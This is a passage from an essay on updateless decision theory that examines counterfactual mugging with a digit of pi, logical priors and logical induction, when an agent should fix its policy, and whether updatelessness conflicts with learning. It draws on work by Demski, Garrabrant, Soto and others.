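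An ur-prior is set without any evidence, so no evidence can contradict 60%, and it is harder to call any choice a distortion. But if Omar chose 60% because it leads to one-boxing, he can't then offer it as his reason for one-boxing.

Averaging over possible initial credences, as in Meacham's second formula, doesn't remove the temptation. Suppose Omar thinks it equally likely that his ur-prior for the usual predictor should be 60% or 40%. The average is 50%, and two-boxing is better by $500. If he raises his confidence in the 60% figure from 50% to 51%, the average rises to 50.2% and he becomes a one-boxer. No one, including Omar, could tell whether that one-point change was an honest judgment.

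A philosopher comparing theories is in a different position from Omar. When critics ask why an agent should obey its initial credences, Meacham answers that we have reason to accept a version of cohesive decision theory to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct prescriptions. Judging a general method for setting priors by how well it does across many cases is an ordinary way to test a theory, and no one has to adjust a prior to suit a particular pair of boxes. But this test doesn't clearly favor one-boxing here, since Meacham counts the one-boxing verdict with transparent boxes against his theory.

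## A digit of pi: how much mathematics the prior may know

An updateless agent ranks policies using a prior that leaves out what it saw in the box. So far, that prior has included all of arithmetic. But if the agent is a computer program, its choice follows from its code by arithmetic, so the prior would include the choice too. A simpler problem, counterfactual mugging, shows how much can depend on one mathematical fact.

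### A coin, then a digit

In the original version, from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $1,000. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $1,000,000, provided that the agent would have paid on tails. Nesov uses $100 and $10,000, but the sums from the boxes work as well. The predictor explains the game and asks for the money only after the coin has landed tails, so the agent never had a chance to commit itself.

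Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 50% × $1,000,000 − 50% × $1,000, or $499,500, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. UDT therefore recommends paying. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, because the coin has already landed and paying gains the agent nothing. In the transparent-box problem, the agent's policy influences what it sees. Here the policy doesn't influence the coin, but the agent's payoff on heads depends on what it would do on tails, which is enough to make the best policy differ from the best act after updating.

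A follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Suppose the predictor uses the 10,001st digit after the decimal point. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks for $1,000. If the digit is even, it pays $1,000,000 to an agent that would have paid had the digit been odd. The digit is 5, so the predictor asks for the $1,000.

| Prior probability that the digit is odd | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
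|---|---|---|
| 50% | $499,500 | $0 |
| 100% | −$1,000 | $0 |

Paying is the better policy if the prior assigns a probability greater than 1 in 1,001 to the digit being even. If the prior already includes the fact that the digit is odd, that probability is zero and refusing to pay is better.

According to the follow-up, an agent that hasn't calculated the digit is as ignorant as one that hasn't seen the coin. It therefore calls it a false intuition that the coin could have landed heads but the digit could not have been even. A commenter asks whether an agent should also pay if the predictor's question is whether zero is even, and if not, what is special about a digit of pi.

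The answer may depend partly on how the predictor chose the digit. Suppose it picked a position at random from the first million digits, about half of which are odd. A prior could include every digit of pi but not the chosen position, and it would still value paying at about $499,500. So even complete mathematical knowledge doesn't favor refusing unless the prior also includes the position. If the predictor instead deliberately chose an odd digit, a policy of paying always loses $1,000. Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* make a similar point, and one argues that with a mathematical coin we can't ignore how the predictor works.

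### What would the agent have done?

If the digit is even, the predictor has to find out whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been odd. It could tell a copy of the agent that the digit is odd and see whether the copy pays. But an agent that can calculate the digit would beat this test by paying only if the digit is really even. When the digit is even, the copy is told that it is odd, calculates that this is false, and pays, so the agent collects the million. When the digit is odd, the agent refuses to pay and keeps its $1,000.

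The predictor therefore needs to know what the agent would do if its own calculation came out odd. One commenter doubts that this question has an answer when the digit is even, since an agent that checked would discover that it is even. The follow-up proposes that the predictor find the routine that calculates the digit, replace its result with "odd", and see what the rest of the program does. This procedure is fairly clear when a single routine handles the digit, but much less clear for a fact like 2 + 2 = 4, which the program uses everywhere.

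If the predictor runs the altered program, the agent has a legitimate reason to doubt its own calculation. When its routine returns "odd", it can't tell whether the digit is odd or someone has tampered with the routine, much as an agent at the boxes may not be able to tell whether it is a simulated copy. We can remove that doubt by having the predictor study the program without running it. Then, if the agent calculates that the digit is odd, it can be sure that it is.

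Such an agent seems to have no reason to pay. But *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which reports discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a designer who can't calculate the digit and is writing a program that can. For her, an instruction to pay is a bet worth $499,500, so she includes it. If the program later reasons from everything it knows, it will prefer to delete the instruction. The *Notes* suggest that it should instead keep a "logical prior" inherited from its creators, who couldn't calculate such things.

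### An agent that can prove what it will do

Suppose the agent is a deterministic program that returns "one-box" when its input is "full". That it does so is a mathematical fact, so a prior that includes all of mathematics gives the two-boxing policy a probability of zero. UDT can't calculate a value for such a policy, just as EDT can't for an act with probability zero, so the agent can't conclude that one-boxing is better. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) state the general requirement that, for an agent to compare its options, a statement such as "I take both boxes" must be neither a contradiction nor a truism to it, so it must not already know the details of its own policy.

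A trembling hand, which makes the agent occasionally act at random, would avoid zero probabilities, but *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how this can go wrong. An agent chooses between $5 and $10, and gets a large reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. Suppose the agent nearly always takes the $5. When it occasionally takes the $10 at random, the predictor still expected the $5, so the agent gets the reward and an extra $5. It learns that the $10 is better, starts taking it regularly, and loses the reward.

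The same thing could happen with the boxes. If the agent randomly takes both boxes once in a thousand times, the predictor can't foresee the lapses, so the large box is usually full when they occur. Each lapse then seems to show that two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

Leaving mathematics out altogether doesn't help either. The agent needs arithmetic to compare $990,010 with $11,000, and has to understand that a good forecast of a program's output usually matches the output. So the prior must include enough mathematics to connect the choice with the forecast, but not enough to settle the choice.

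### Probabilities for unproved statements

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates its absence with Alexei, a video game player who can hold the whole game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he has no doubt about how a given game works. Real agents do have logical uncertainty. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, starts by asking the reader for the digit of pi at position 10^100. Nobody can calculate it, and it seems sensible to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%.

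Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of everything that follows from them, including the digit. The usual defense of this rule is that a bookmaker could offer anyone who broke it a set of bets that was sure to lose them money. But Demski and colleagues point out that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows no more than the person betting. A bookmaker who has finished a long calculation does know more, and losing money to him isn't a sign of irrationality.

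In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed *logical induction*, which requires only that nobody can easily exploit the agent's beliefs. We can picture those beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price is the probability the agent gives the statement. Programs with limited computing time trade the shares while a slower process keeps proving theorems. The prices must not let any of these programs make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

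Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit is odd" at 20 cents for one uncalculated digit of pi after another. About half of the shares would pay $1, so a simple program could buy them all and make an average of 30 cents on each. Prices therefore have to move toward 50 cents. Once a digit becomes easy to calculate, programs that calculate it will drive the share's price close to $1 or $0.

This gives an agent a reasonable probability for a digit it hasn't calculated, but the guarantee holds only in the long run. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's prior "terrible" because its earliest probabilities can be almost anything.

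### When to stop calculating

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* builds an updateless agent from the market. The agent runs the market briefly and chooses a policy, using the early prices as its prior. It then runs the market for much longer, treats the later prices as observations, and follows the policy in acting on them.

For example, suppose the 10,001st digit takes this agent an hour to calculate. If it chooses its policy after a minute, the price of "odd" is about 50 cents and paying is the best policy, so it will pay even after it has calculated the digit. If it chooses after two hours, the price is about $1 and it refuses. If it chooses after a millisecond, the market price may not yet reflect the fact that half of all digits are odd. The price might then be anything, and the agent might accept an absurd deal or reject an excellent one.

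So an earlier choice lets the agent pay in cases where the digit is easier to calculate, but it also makes the agent take crazier possibilities seriously. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance about when to stop. A commenter asks whether a still earlier stage of the market could choose the stopping time, but then someone has to choose that earlier stage. Another commenter warns that an agent that stops too early may give up control to beings that don't exist, while one that stops too late may miss chances to cooperate with others.

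The stopping time also matters if the agent can simulate its predictor. Suppose the large box is opaque, but the predictor is a fairly simple program and the agent has enough computing power to run it. The agent can then calculate whether the box is full, which is as good as looking inside. If it updates on the result, it takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent in full, but it may still be able to work out that an agent of this kind takes both boxes. If so, it leaves the large box empty, and the agent gets nearly a million dollars less than it would have without the computing power to run the predictor.

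An agent that chooses its policy early can avoid this. If the predictor can simulate the short calculation in which the agent chooses, it responds to the policy, and the best policy is to one-box predictably, though how predictably depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box, the agent can one-box 96% of the time and average $1,000,040. If the predictor puts in money in proportion to its confidence, one-boxing 96% of the time averages $960,040, and the agent does best by one-boxing every time.

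Sometimes the prior has to leave out even the agent's own existence. In another example from *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a creator examines a program and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The program would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. It has a reason to plant if it chooses its policy before it has inferred that it exists. But if the creator has included the program's existence in its starting axioms, there may be no stage early enough for it to choose that way.

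### Staying updateless and learning

In 2024 Demski argued that updatelessness conflicts with learning. In one of his examples, a predictor returns every week and always uses the same coin or the same digit. If the digit had been even, the predictor would have paid the agent $1,000,000 in every week in which the agent would have paid $1,000 on an odd digit. Under a 50% prior, paying has an expected value of $499,500 in the hundredth week, as in the first. But by then the agent has paid $100,000, even though it has long known that the digit is odd.

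The repetition may make paying feel more foolish, but as a commenter replied, it's much like a single demand for a recurring payment. Demski came to prefer a different example. To learn about an unfamiliar world, an agent needs a broad prior, which gives some weight to many strange possibilities. In one of them, lizards like agents that update, so they reward anyone who would have updated on Earth. Like the contrary predictor, the lizards can outweigh the usual predictor if their reward is large enough, and an updateless agent keeps counting them after it finds itself on Earth.

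A broad prior contains many such creatures. Some might reward the opposite behavior, and a commenter suggests that the two kinds could cancel out. Demski concedes that he overstated the problem but doubts that everything cancels.

To make the conflict precise, he considers two conditions. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, and let Pₙ be the result of updating it on everything the agent has learned by time *n*. One condition, *learning-UDT*, requires that for every *n*, all the agent's decisions after some time are best by Pₙ. Its decisions must therefore eventually be best by both P₀ and each later Pₙ. This is impossible if the predictor comes every week, because paying is best by P₀, while refusing is best by the agent's probabilities after it calculates the digit. An agent can meet the condition only if problems like this never arise, or if its prior excludes them.

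Under *eventual learning*, the agent at time *t* chooses its policy using the probabilities it had at an earlier time *f*(*t*), which may lag far behind *t* but must grow without limit. Suppose that in week *t* the agent uses what it knew in week √*t*, rounded down, and that it calculates the digit in week 10. It pays every week from week 10 through week 99, for a total of $90,000. In week 100 it uses what it knew in week 10 and stops paying.

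With the transparent boxes, the rule would have the odd effect of making the agent's payoff depend on how quickly it decides. After seeing the million in week 10, this agent leaves the small box if it chooses at once but takes both boxes if it waits until week 100. A predictor that foresees the delay will leave the large box empty. Demski uses eventual learning to show what a purely updateless agent may fail to do, but he doesn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

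He also imagines a critic who finds both ways out unacceptable. If the agent will eventually update, the critic argues, it has a reason to modify itself now so that it won't. (DiGiovanni, who denies that an earlier self has authority over a later one, would not be troubled by this.) If the agent instead adopts a prior that excludes lizards, it needs a reason to think that worlds with lizards are impossible, or its prior is a delusion. Demski concedes that such worlds are possible. The critic seems right about the second option. Giving the lizards a probability of zero because they get in the way of learning means choosing a prior for its results, as Omar did when he talked himself into 60%. Giving them a very low probability because they need a long and complicated description is more defensible, but it may not be enough if the rewards are large.

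### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé and colleagues proposed that an updateless agent should revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had overlooked. Their proposal also lets the agent do so after reflecting on the principles for choosing a prior. Demski defends this second kind of revision with another story about a designer, who wants to give a machine her own prior but can't tell which of two candidates describes it better. The machine will be able to find out. If it stays updateless between the two, it may sacrifice a great deal for the sake of the wrong one, so the designer would want it to learn which is right and then use that one. Demski thinks people are in the machine's position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

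A commenter doubts that this requires any departure from UDT. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. Ordinary UDT already recommends doing the calculation and then opening the right envelope. Demski replies that this works only if the payoff in each possible world depends only on what is done in that world. He imagines a machine that gives equal odds to rainbows or puppies being valuable, and will find out which. Filling its world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. The best policy, worth 95 on average, is to make whichever turns out to be valuable.

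But in each possibility, what the machine would do in the other might also have value. If rainbows are valuable, they are then worth 100 in both possibilities, so always making rainbows is worth 50% × 200, or 100. Making whichever is valuable is still worth only 95. The updateless machine therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that only puppies are valuable. Demski admits that such "nosy" possibilities may be nonsense, but he thinks it is hard to exclude all nonsense from a broad prior.

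Another commenter raises a more general objection. An agent can't tell in advance which updates are safe, and a predictor could punish it for revising its prior just as easily as for updating on a full box. The objection is correct, so open-mindedness can't guarantee the best result as judged by the original prior. Demski answers that an agent can get some of the benefits of both approaches by paying only some of the time. Suppose it has $5,000 and expects five demands for $1,000, all based on the same coin, with $1,000,000 at stake each time. If its heads and tails versions bargain by maximizing the product of their final sums, it pays twice. That leaves $3,000 on tails and $2,005,000 on heads. This compromise still requires the agent to decide which of its possible versions take part in the bargaining.

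Martín Soto (2024) is more pessimistic. In a comment on his post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he agrees that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants to do as well as possible by a given prior. But he expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complicated environments, because a bad prior can trap them and agents with different priors may fail to coordinate. For example, if two agents are dividing a million dollars and each starts out convinced that the other will give in to a firm demand, each may commit to demanding $900,000, and both get nothing. Neither will change its demand when it learns about the other's prior, unless its policy already allowed for that.

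### What the theorems prove

*Understanding Trust* gives some mathematical support to the idea that an updateless agent would want to remain one. Demski and colleagues say that an agent's properties *tile* if the agent has no motive to change them. They assume a fair world, where an agent's prospects depend on its outward behavior and not on how it thinks. Then for every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behavior without it and is worth just as much. So an agent that chooses a whole policy at once, as in UDT1.1, never strictly prefers to modify itself.

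Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a realistic agent can't work out its whole policy in advance. They also prove results for the original UDT, which chooses a response to one observation at a time. The most interesting of these covers an agent that doesn't know what it will do later but knows it will use the same decision rule. This result relies on strong assumptions. Each act of self-modification may change only one response, and the agent must be able to judge how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is. They compare this ability to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is.

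These results show when an agent will be content with its way of choosing, judged by its own prior, but not whether that prior is any good. For agents with logical uncertainty, Demski and colleagues have only conjectures, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

They do offer a useful example of how an updateless agent can learn. The predictor uses a biased coin, and every possible bias is equally likely. The agent watches some practice tosses before the real one. It is asked to pay $1,000 if the real toss lands tails, and it can receive $1,000,000 if the toss lands heads. Suppose it sees 1,000 practice tosses, all tails. The probability of another tails is now 1,001/1,002, just high enough to make paying a bad bet. If the predictor bases its reward on what the agent would do after seeing these same practice tosses, UDT recommends refusing.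 If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, UDT recommends paying, as with a fair coin.

So the agent should use the evidence the predictor lets it use, and doesn't have to decide for itself what to forget. This would also help with the boxes, where the full-box rule fixes the observation that matters. But the agent still needs a prior over biases and predictors, and nobody has yet extended the idea to things the agent learns by calculation.

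### Leaving out a known theorem

An agent that has calculated the 10,001st digit can still rank policies as though the digit might be even without deceiving itself about arithmetic, as a side bet shows. Suppose a bookmaker offers a $600 ticket that pays $1,000 if the digit is odd, and the predictor ignores the sale. By the 50% prior, buying the ticket blindly loses $100 on average. But the agent can also rank programs to run, as the *Notes* propose, and one program calculates the digit and buys the ticket only if it is odd. By the same prior, this program gains $400 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $200. The agent therefore does the calculation, finds a 5, and buys the ticket. It would pay up to $1,000 for the ticket because it knows the digit is odd, and it still hands $1,000 to the predictor.

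An updateless agent can go on paying without refusing to do the calculation or persuading itself that it made a mistake. Like the judge who sets aside a confession she believes, it can leave a theorem out of one decision while relying on it everywhere else. If it instead persuaded itself that the digit was as likely to be even as odd, it would turn down the $600 ticket and miss a sure $400. That would distort its beliefs about mathematics, just as doubting a visible million would distort its beliefs about money.

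So the agent needs no false belief about the digit, just as it needed none about the boxes, but it is harder to say why it should pay. Someone who pays after a coin toss can say that he cares about the world where the coin landed heads. But there is no possible world where the digit is even, and a commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* objects that an agent should care about what mathematical statements describe, not about the statements themselves.

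The designer's reason is better, because she didn't know the digit when she told her machine to pay. But that reason applies only to facts she didn't know. If she had given the machine a table of the first million digits of pi and had read it herself, telling the machine to pay over the 10,001st digit would have lost her $1,000 too.
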